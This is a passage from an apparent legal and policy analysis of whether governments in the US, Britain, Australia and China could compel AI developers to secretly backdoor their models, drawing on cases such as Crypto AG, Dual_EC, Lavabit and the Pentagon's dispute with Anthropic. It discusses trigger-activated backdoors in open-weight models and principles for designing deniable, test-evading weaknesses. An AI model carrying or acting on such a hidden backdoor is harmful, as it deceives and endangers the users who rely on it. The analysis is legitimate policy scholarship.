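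Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the court's last annual approval expires, and that companies must still hand over material. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. In testimony reported there, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply. McDaniel found a similar worry in Congress, although people on all sides expected a company's legal challenge to fail. The administration wants the outgoing Congress to renew the law because the incoming Democratic majority would probably add stronger warrant requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates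 push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

National security letters are also known for their secrecy, but they can compel much less. The FBI can send one to a communications company without asking a judge, and it can forbid the company to reveal the letter by certifying that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as endangering national security or an investigation. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not discuss its full contents until 2015. Recipients can now ask a court to review the secrecy requirement. Letters to communications companies cover only customer details and billing records, so the FBI can't use one to make a developer build or change anything.

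### The All Writs Act and CALEA

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. A judge who has issued a warrant can use the Act to make a third party help carry it out. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court approved an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled on two lines. The company's own equipment was involved, the work was easy, and the FBI couldn't do it alone. The Court added that judges may not impose unreasonable burdens.

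A developer could object that a backdoor would not help with any existing case. A court can use the All Writs Act only in support of a warrant or proceeding, usually one about a particular person or device, but someone who plants a backdoor in an open-weight model is preparing for users nobody has yet identified.

American courts have considered at least one order to use a product to spy on its user. The FBI wanted to listen to people in a car through the car's built-in emergency phone system, and a lower court ordered the company that ran the system to help. In 2003, a federal appeals court ruled two to one, on narrow grounds, that the order went too far. The wiretap law requires a minimum of interference with the customer's service, and the eavesdropping stopped emergency calls from working. Section 702 contains much the same phrase, but a well-made backdoor interferes with almost nothing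 until its trigger appears, so this ruling wouldn't help a developer much.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that the police can carry out wiretaps. Congress has therefore already forced one industry to design access into its products, though it did so in a published statute. Defenders of American products often point out that CALEA does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require "any specific design" of equipment, services or features. It also exempts information services, which would probably include an AI chatbot. But the limit on design requirements does not bar the government from using other laws, and it refers only to law enforcement, not to intelligence agencies.

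American anti-hacking law doesn't clearly forbid state sabotage either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage other people's computers with malicious code, but exempts "lawfully authorized" intelligence activity. The Chinese ban on malicious programs contains no such exemption on its face. But the American exemption applies only to activity that another law authorizes, so an agency couldn't use it to compel a developer.

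### Three companies that refused

In late 2007, Yahoo refused to obey directives issued under the Protect America Act, the short-lived predecessor of section 702, arguing that they violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in April 2008, and the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo began handing over data while it appealed, and it lost the appeal that August. The court published a redacted ruling in January 2009 without naming the company, and the public didn't learn it was Yahoo until 2013.

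Yahoo had lawyers, a hearing and an appeal, but its customers knew nothing about the case. It concerned only data, so Yahoo never had to argue about altering its product, and the judges had no reason to say whether "assistance" could include such changes.

Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, had about 410,000 users, including Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted to record who was exchanging messages with one account, and demanded the private keys that protected every customer's traffic. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to write code for $3,500 that would log only the target's data, but the government declined. After a judge ordered him to surrender the keys, he delivered them on paper in type too small to use. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy.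 Levison did so and closed the service, and a secrecy order prevented him from telling his customers why.

An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, but only because Levison had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court. Of the three cases, this one is the closest to compelled sabotage, since the FBI could have used the keys to read everyone's traffic, although it promised to look at only one account. Levison could protect his customers by shutting down, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to refuse before release, because closing the company afterwards wouldn't remove the model from anyone's computer.

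In February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, used the All Writs Act to order Apple to write new software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. It was the work phone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had the phone but not the passcode. Apple was to produce a version of its operating system that would not erase the phone after ten wrong guesses, would remove the delays between guesses, and would let a computer enter them. Apple could restrict the software to this one phone and keep it on its own premises. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

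Apple refused and published its reasons. It argued that Congress had chosen in CALEA not to give the government such a power, that the burden was unreasonable, and that the order violated the First Amendment. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some earlier cases, and Apple's phones run only software Apple has signed, so Apple said the order forced it to write and endorse a message it rejected. The government replied that the order concerned what the code did, not what it expressed. In a footnote, the government also suggested that it could demand the source code and signing key and do the work itself if Apple preferred. An agency with a developer's weights and release credentials could likewise tamper with a model without help from the developer's engineers.

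On 29 February a magistrate judge in New York, James Orenstein, refused a similar request in a drug case. The phone ran an older operating system that Apple already knew how to get past, so the government was asking for much less work. Orenstein still held that judges could not use the All Writs Act to grant powers that Congress had considered and not adopted. No appeals court settled the disagreement. The government dropped the California case in March, after an outside party found a way into the phone, and the New York case in April, after someone supplied the passcode.

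A developer ordered to plant a backdoor would have better arguments than Apple had. The San Bernardino order was public and concerned one phone, and the phone's owner, Farook's employer, had consented. A backdoor order would require the developer to deceive all its customers by publishing an altered model as a normal release, which makes the compelled-speech argument stronger. But Orenstein's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a secret order might never reach an ordinary court.

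### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fulfil them ahead of other work. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that it doesn't supply sabotaged models. Congress wrote the priority rules to get goods and services to the military and its contractors, so making a company sabotage what it sells to everyone else would be a strange use of them. The act imposes no general duty to keep orders secret, although the government can classify a contract.

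In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use this act against Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow its models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

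Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's affiliates and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Because Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, the courts never had to decide whether that act could force a developer to lift its restrictions.

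The Pentagon's justification closely resembled the argument about Chinese models. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model after it has been installed on military systems or see what the military types into it. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might poison a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said the difference was that they could not trust Anthropic.

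Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, and that the designation didn't meet the terms of the statute Hegseth cited. That statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin pointed out that many defence suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to an update undetected. She would not infer from this ability, or from a public contract dispute, that Anthropic was likely to do so.

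Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute. The company challenged that designation before a federal appeals court in Washington and lost by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even without a bad motive. The test, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, so their ruling is not a finding that Anthropic had planted a backdoor or meant to. At the hearing in May, however, two of the judges suggested that an unpredictable model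 and a lack of trust in its vendor might be reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the California court has permanently blocked one designation but the other remains in force, so military contractors still have to keep Claude out of the work it covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case.

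The episode is good evidence of what an American administration will do to a developer that refuses it. According to evidence that Lin accepted, the government's measures could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Hegseth has conceded that he had no statutory basis for the ban on all business with contractors. This is the kind of extra-legal pressure that critics describe in China.

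But the Pentagon's demand was very different from an order to commit sabotage. Hegseth made it in person, and Anthropic could discuss it with the press and take the government to court. He wanted fewer restrictions on the military's own use of Claude, not a hidden defect in anyone else's copy. The disputed restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The case therefore doesn't show whether the government would ask a developer for a backdoor, or whether the developer would agree.

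### The June 2026 restriction on foreign access

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. RANE, a risk-analysis company, reports that the decision followed Amazon's finding that researchers could get around Mythos 5's safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the order required licences before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use the models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign from American users, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

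A government that can cut off a developer's foreign sales within days has a strong means of pressure, much like Chinese officials' control over licences and exports. It could use this power to punish a refusal without mentioning the refusal. Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened in June. Customers noticed at once that the June order had made the models unavailable, whereas a backdoor is useful only while customers keep using the model and suspect nothing. The export restrictions that China is planning may also reach open-weight models, according to a July report that RANE cites.

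### Chinese suspicion of American products

Chinese officials make the same kind of argument about American technology. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits, and Washington had recently agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely.

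The Chinese regulator could cite a public proposal to change the product, which writers on DeepSeek usually cannot. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way of verifying their location. But Congress had not passed the bill, and a feature that a published law requires is not secret. The regulator had reason to think that some American politicians wanted control over exported chips, but this was weak evidence of a backdoor in the H20 chips that Chinese customers had already bought. China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases from Nvidia, since it was promoting its own chips.

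China's Ministry of State Security issued a different warning in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially serve mainland China, so many Chinese programmers reach their models through relay services, which pass requests on to the American companies. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*, the ministry warned that some relay operators store data without proper encryption or secretly substitute cheaper models, and that some relay platforms contain backdoors that could be used to steal accounts and spy on developers' devices. "Backdoor" here means a hidden way into a computer system. Because the ministry was accusing the relay services, its warning is not evidence that Chinese intelligence has found, or even suspects, a backdoor in Claude or GPT.

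### How alike the two systems are

A foreign customer has good reason to think the two legal systems are alike. Section 702 exists to collect foreigners' communications, and the "assistance" it requires is about as vague as "support". The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a foreigner's home in Mexico. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government would intercept their communications. They had little way to prove this because the targets were secret. Rulings against the government can also stay secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* accuses the administration of withholding a 2026 ruling that criticized how agencies searched for Americans' messages. A company in Berlin that uses an American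 model would get no notice of a secret directive and would have little chance of challenging it.

Anthropic's treatment strengthens this case because it weakens the assumption that American companies that refuse government demands face only the penalties set by statute. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company argued in its petition for a rehearing that the appeals ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

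The best reply is that Anthropic is still fighting the government in court and has partly won. In a 59-page opinion, a judge found the government's reasons for calling the company a potential saboteur implausible. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google. If the lawyer Yang interviewed about Huawei is right, a Chinese company has no comparable route through the courts. The two countries' statutes are vague in similar places, but American judges have sometimes read the vague words against the government, as Orenstein did when he refused a demand much milder than a backdoor.

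American developers have more protection from legal compulsion than Chinese developers. An American developer ordered to sabotage its own model could argue that no known legal power authorizes the order, and would have a reasonable chance of winning. A Chinese developer could make similar arguments from the text of Chinese law but would have nowhere safe to make them. However, the American protection helps foreign customers only if the developer objects. If the developer agreed to help, no judge would have reason to review the request. Neither of the best-known American cases of tampering with security products, the NSA's dealings with RSA and Crypto AG, began with a company refusing an order.

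## British and Australian orders to change a product

American courts never settled whether the government could make Apple write new software for the FBI. British and Australian statutes let a minister order a company to build something new into its systems and keep quiet about it. Both countries call this order a technical capability notice and have published the rules for issuing one. Neither parliament had AI in mind, but these laws are the closest published equivalent to a power to compel sabotage.

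### Technical capability notices in Britain

Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to build or keep the ability to give the authorities access. The notice is meant to ensure that the company can act quickly when an agency later brings a warrant to intercept communications, hack a device or collect data in bulk. It doesn't itself allow anyone to read a message. According to the government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025), a notice about encryption requires a company to maintain the ability to remove the encryption when a warrant arrives, but not to remove it before then. That distinction matters little to customers who chose a service because the company had no key, since the company would have to redesign the service to obey.

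The home secretary must first consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility, the number of users and the public interest in secure communications. The notice can impose only the kinds of obligation that Parliament has approved in regulations. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. The commissioner considers whether the home secretary could lawfully and reasonably find the notice necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the home secretary can take the decision to the chief commissioner, whose refusal is final.

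A company that objects can send the notice back for review. The home secretary must then consult a commissioner and a technical advisory board, normally within 180 days, and needs the chief commissioner's approval to confirm or vary the notice. The company doesn't have to build anything during the review. Since a 2024 act amended the law, it also can't make changes in that time that would reduce its ability to help with warrants, but it can still issue routine security patches. The act also introduced notification notices, which require a company to notify the home secretary before it makes certain changes to its services. In Hansard (2025), the record of Parliament's debates, a minister presents the regulations that define which changes count.

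The company and its staff need the home secretary's permission to reveal that a notice exists. The government can give a notice to a company abroad and can require work abroad. It can take a foreign company to court over a notice about interception, but it can enforce a notice about hacking into devices only against someone in Britain.

The same act contains a broader power, the national security notice, which applies only to operators in Britain. It can require "any conduct for the purpose of facilitating anything done by an intelligence service", which is about as wide as the Chinese duty to support intelligence work. But the British power has more limits. A judicial commissioner must approve each notice, and the home secretary can't use one if its main purpose is something that needs a warrant. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the act provides that conduct required by such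 a notice is "treated as lawful for all purposes", so a British company could not refuse on the ground that tampering with its customers' computers is a crime.

The campaign group Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* warns that these powers extend to deceiving customers, because a notice could require "the sending of false security updates". That would be compelled sabotage in the full sense, but the warning is based on the breadth of the powers rather than a known case. The code of practice gives much milder examples, such as routing a message along a safer path or keeping a pool of trusted staff for sensitive services, but it also says that the government can't list every step it might require.

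### Apple's encrypted backups

Apple holds the keys to most of what its customers store in iCloud, so it can unlock that data when it receives a warrant. Its optional Advanced Data Protection setting leaves the keys on the customer's devices, where Apple can't reach them. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly gave Apple a notice requiring access to data protected by the setting, for users worldwide. The Washington Post reported the order in February, and Apple withdrew the setting from Britain that month instead of complying, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

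Apple took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about official surveillance. The government argued that the existence of the case and the names of the parties should remain secret. Two judges, Singh and Johnson, rejected that argument in April 2025. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, along with two individuals, then brought their own claim.

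The tribunal still allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny that it had issued the notice. Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action on encryption* (2025) reports that the judges planned to hear the case on "assumed facts", which would have let the lawyers argue in public about the notice without official confirmation that it existed.

American politicians did more than the tribunal to change the order. President Trump described it as "something that you hear about with China". On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way into Americans' data. The Financial Times later reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September that covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October because circumstances had changed,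 and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

By then the secrecy had become hard to defend, although the British information regulator upheld the refusal to confirm or deny as late as February, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The tribunal ruled against the government on 19 November. The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes the judges' finding that the government "has not established that it would be damaging to national security" to reveal that Apple had received a notice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes their remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

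The ruling concerns only whether the notice exists, and the judges left its contents for later. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) issued two further judgments that the public can't read, and they expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The order stands until then. British customers still can't use Advanced Data Protection, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

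The order became public within weeks, which is weak evidence that orders to large companies are hard to keep secret. The government doesn't publish the names of companies that receive notices, so nobody outside can say how many never leaked. The secrecy also had effects beyond Britain. In a letter that Carmichael and colleagues quote, two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice-president and attorney general, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

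Like Lavabit's owner, Apple could withdraw the service, and its customers could see that it was gone. An AI developer loses that option once people have downloaded its weights. The notice was also about reading data. Apple would have had to weaken its product to comply, but nobody asked it to make the product give customers false or harmful results.

### AI developers under British law

No British court or regulator has ruled publicly on whether an AI developer is a telecommunications operator, but a company that runs a chatbot probably is one. The definition covers any service that helps people create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and under the act, an exchange between a person and a machine counts as a communication. If the developer is an operator, a notice could require it to maintain a way of copying a suspect's chats, which would be a demand for data.

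It is much less clear that a notice could require a backdoor in an open-weight model. Websites count as operators only to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service. A developer that offers its weights for download may be an operator for the download site, but it provides no service when the model runs on someone else's computer. A government lawyer could answer that the act covers help with hacking, and that a model which leaks files from a target's machine is a hacking tool. But the warrant would have to cover a target who is usually unknown before release, and a commissioner would have good reason to find a change to everyone's copy disproportionate.

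A national security notice could go further, at least for a developer in Britain such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and releases the open-weight Gemma models. But a backdoor that collected information would ordinarily need a hacking warrant, so a notice couldn't have such collection as its main purpose. A backdoor that only gave a foreign army bad advice would collect nothing, and it would more easily fit the law's wording about helping an intelligence service. It is unclear whether a commissioner would approve it.

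A developer could also argue from human rights law. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia couldn't require the messaging service Telegram to weaken encryption for all its users to read a few users' messages. British courts must take the European court's rulings into account. A backdoor in every copy of a model raises a similar objection, but the judgment concerned private messages, so it would apply most naturally to a backdoor that exposed people's data.

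### Australia's three instruments

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed in December 2018, has a wider reach. It applies to "designated communications providers", a category that includes anyone who supplies software likely to be used with an online service that has users in Australia. An AI developer, whether American, Chinese or Australian, would find it hard to argue that this description leaves it out. The act creates three instruments:

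- A **technical assistance request** asks a company to help voluntarily and protects it from civil liability if it does.
- A **technical assistance notice** orders a company to give help that it is already able to give. The head of a police force or of ASIO, the domestic security service, can issue one.
- A **technical capability notice** orders a company to build a new ability to help. The attorney-general issues it, with the agreement of the communications minister.

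The help can include installing software, changing a service or substituting another service. It can also include hiding an agency's covert actions, but not by making false statements or acting dishonestly. A developer that published a tampered model as a normal release would probably have to do both.

A company that disobeys a compulsory notice faces a fine, worth about 10 million Australian dollars when the act passed. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission faces up to five years in prison. A company has a defence if it would have to do the work in another country and the work would break that country's law. An American developer could use this defence if the work had to be done in the United States and would break American law.

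The act doesn't require a judge to approve a notice in advance. Before issuing a capability notice, the attorney-general must normally consult the company for 28 days, and the company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. The attorney-general must consider their report but doesn't have to follow it. The company can also ask a court to decide whether a notice is lawful. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, recommended that a tribunal should approve compulsory notices.

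Under the act, the two Australian agencies with the most interest in foreign computers can only ask developers for voluntary help. These are ASIS, which spies abroad, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications. ASIO, by contrast, can seek a compulsory notice to protect national security.

Police agencies made seven voluntary requests under the act up to June 2019 and 11 in the following year, and they issued no compulsory notices in either period. ASIO leaves its figures out of its public annual report, but its head, Mike Burgess, told a parliamentary committee in August 2020 that it had used the powers fewer than 20 times. An AI developer could have received a request, since the published figures don't include the companies' names or the work involved. The figures suggest that Australian agencies at first got the help they wanted through voluntary requests.

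### Whether a backdoor is a "systemic weakness"

The act's main safeguard is a ban on making a company build a "systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" into a form of electronic protection. A weakness is systemic if it "affects a whole class of technology", but not if the company introduces it selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Even then, the company mustn't create a material risk that an unauthorized outsider could access other people's secure information.

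Critics objected that Parliament hadn't defined "class of technology". If the class is all smartphones, the government could order a weakness in every copy of one company's phone. In its explanatory memorandum, the government interpreted the ban more broadly, saying that one model of phone, or one particular form of software, can be a class by itself. Renwick thought "vulnerability" added nothing to "weakness" and proposed clearer wording. No published Australian case has settled the matter.

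On the memorandum's reading, a backdoor in an open-weight model looks systemic, because every user receives the same altered file. An agency could reply that the backdoor is selective because its trigger activates it only for the target. I think the developer has the stronger argument, because the exception is for a weakness put into the target's technology, and this weakness would be in everyone's copy. Anyone who discovered or guessed the trigger could also use it.

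The government has a better reply, based on the term "electronic protection". The act defines the term as including authentication and encryption, and the weights of a language model are neither. If a model writes insecure code for one project, as in the example of the missing access check, the developer hasn't weakened any authentication or encryption in the model itself. The weakness appears later, in software that somebody else builds with the model's help. A court might decide that this still undermines authentication, but it could also hold that the ban doesn't apply. The developer would then have to rely on the requirement that a notice be reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible, and on the limits on dishonest concealment.

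### The four countries compared

The table compares these powers with the Chinese and American ones. The last row covers only what is public, and because each country has secrecy rules, the absence of a public record is weak evidence that nothing happened.

| | China | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Express power to alter a product** | None for secret sabotage; a general duty to support intelligence work. Public rules can require changes to a model's content. | None for secret sabotage; section 702 requires "assistance" with collecting communications | Yes, for telecommunications operators, mainly to make warrants workable | Yes, for a wide range of companies including software suppliers, with a ban on systemic weaknesses |
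| **Secrecy** | Duty to keep intelligence work secret; detention or prosecution for leaks | Section 702 directives are secret; the FBI can impose secrecy on its letters | No disclosure without the home secretary's permission | Up to five years in prison for unauthorized disclosure |
| **Prior independent approval** | None for requests for support | A court approves section 702 procedures each year, but not each directive | A judicial commissioner approves each notice | None required by the 2018 act |
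| **Means of challenge** | Complaint to the authorities; no known case of a company challenging an order in court | Federal courts, sometimes in secret | Review by the home secretary, then the tribunal | Assessment by an expert and a retired judge; the courts |
| **Protection of foreign users** | Little in the law and no known way to enforce it | Weak; section 702 exists to collect foreigners' communications | The proportionality test has no nationality limit, but Apple's first notice reached users worldwide | The systemic weakness ban has no nationality limit |
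| **Known use against an AI developer** | No known order for a backdoor | No known order for a backdoor; the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over its usage restrictions | None known | None known |

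## How states have obtained secret help from companies

In the best-documented cases of tampered products, intelligence agencies bought the company, paid it, or made a contract depend on it altering the product. They didn't rely on a legal duty to help, although the laws described so far give them several ways to argue that a company has one. The cases involve encryption machines, network equipment, video calls and tax software, but no AI models, so they are better evidence of how states get secret cooperation than of whether any state has sought it from an AI developer.

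### Crypto AG

For decades, governments bought encryption machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG to keep their diplomats' and soldiers' messages secret. It had customers in more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes how they used it, drawing on a 96-page internal CIA history and a German counterpart.

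The cooperation grew out of a friendship between Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, and William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker. Hagelin had spent part of the Second World War in the United States, where the army ordered about 140,000 of his cipher machines. Over dinner with Friedman in Washington in 1951, he agreed to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. The Americans offered him up to $700,000 for lost sales, and in 1960 the CIA paid him $855,000 to renew the deal, plus a retainer of $70,000 a year. American officials could also have threatened to flood his market with surplus army machines.

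At this stage Hagelin was withholding good products from some customers, but he wasn't sabotaging what he sold them. American officials had considered asking him to let them rig his machines, but Friedman was convinced that Hagelin would think this went too far. Their chance came in the mid-1960s, when Hagelin needed outside help to move from mechanical to electronic machines. An NSA analyst had realized that a circuit could seem to produce endless random characters while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto released the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The company sold secure models to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest of the world. The developer of an open-weight model can't give secure versions to some users and rigged ones to others in this way.

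In 1970 the two agencies bought the company for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies. The chief executives and just one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved. It was hard to keep the secret from the hundreds of other employees, because engineers kept noticing that the algorithms were weak and managers had to stop them from fixing the problem. In 1977 the company fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. He had apparently repaired the Syrians' machines without permission. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't break it. By the time executives found out, the factory had built it into 50 machines, which the company sold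 to banks to keep the algorithm away from foreign governments.

The agencies decided they needed someone inside the company whom the engineers wouldn't dare contradict. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, who met American and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought finished designs back to Zug. The agencies also adopted principles for rigged algorithms. The usual statistical tests must not detect the weakness, and if somebody found it, the company must be able to blame a faulty implementation or human error. The coding model in the earlier example, which leaves out an access check, would easily meet the second requirement.

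Suspicion arose long before the operation ended. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the rigging. Crypto paid $1 million for his release, which the BND secretly supplied. Buehler then began talking to Swiss journalists, and at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran resumed buying almost at once. The BND left the partnership in 1993 because it feared exposure, but the CIA continued alone until 2018. Customers who stayed had heard allegations but had no proof, and the chief executive denied the allegations on Swiss television. CIA historians thought his performance might have saved the programme.

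The evidence is unusually strong for a secret operation. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) examined the CIA history and confirmed that it was authentic, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial English translation of the committee's findings. The committee also found that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. With American consent, the service used the weaknesses to read other countries' messages, but it told no defence minister until 2019. In 1994 and 1995 the federal police tried and failed to establish who owned Crypto, while the intelligence service withheld what it knew. In its original report, GPDel (2020) accused the present service of playing down the affair's relevance.

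The committee concluded that Swiss law allowed the intelligence service and a foreign agency to use a Swiss company together to gather information about other countries. That permission did not oblige the company to help, and because the CIA owned the company, nobody needed to compel it.

Crypto was probably not unusual in its industry. The committee had seen a Swiss fact sheet in 2007 showing that many makers of encryption devices built in weaknesses for some customers, and that American and allied agencies were responsible for the practice. In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that a second Swiss firm, Omnisec, had sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies and the bank UBS. Former Western officials told Miller that the CIA had used money from Crypto to buy another encryption company and prop up a third.

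### Dual_EC, RSA and Juniper

The NSA also got a weakness into products made by American companies it didn't own. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The NSA wrote a random-number generator called Dual_EC and pressed NIST, the American standards agency, to adopt it. NIST approved it as one of four methods that federal agencies could use.

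The generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work back from the result to the number. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It releases most of sQ as its random output, then computes sP to get its next secret number. Whoever chose the two points may know a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper who has d can recover sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, then multiply it by d. Because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the eavesdropper now has the generator's next secret number and can compute all its later output.

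In 2007, Microsoft researchers showed that whoever picked the points might have kept d, but they could not show that the NSA had done so. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 provided evidence of intent, including a memo that called the algorithm's adoption a "challenge in finesse". NIST withdrew its support for the algorithm in 2014.

By then Dual_EC had been the default generator for years in BSafe, a toolkit that the security company RSA sold to other software makers. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported, citing two sources, that RSA had received $10 million in a deal with the NSA that made Dual_EC the default. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. In a reply quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, RSA categorically denied that it had entered a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator.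 It said it had chosen Dual_EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. A post for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, called this an "artfully worded quasi-denial", and the wording does not rule out a payment to use a generator that RSA believed was sound.

Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company. If so, RSA weakened its own product for about nine years without anyone there having to hide what they knew. An agency can get a company's help through this kind of deception even if it has no power to order the company to help.

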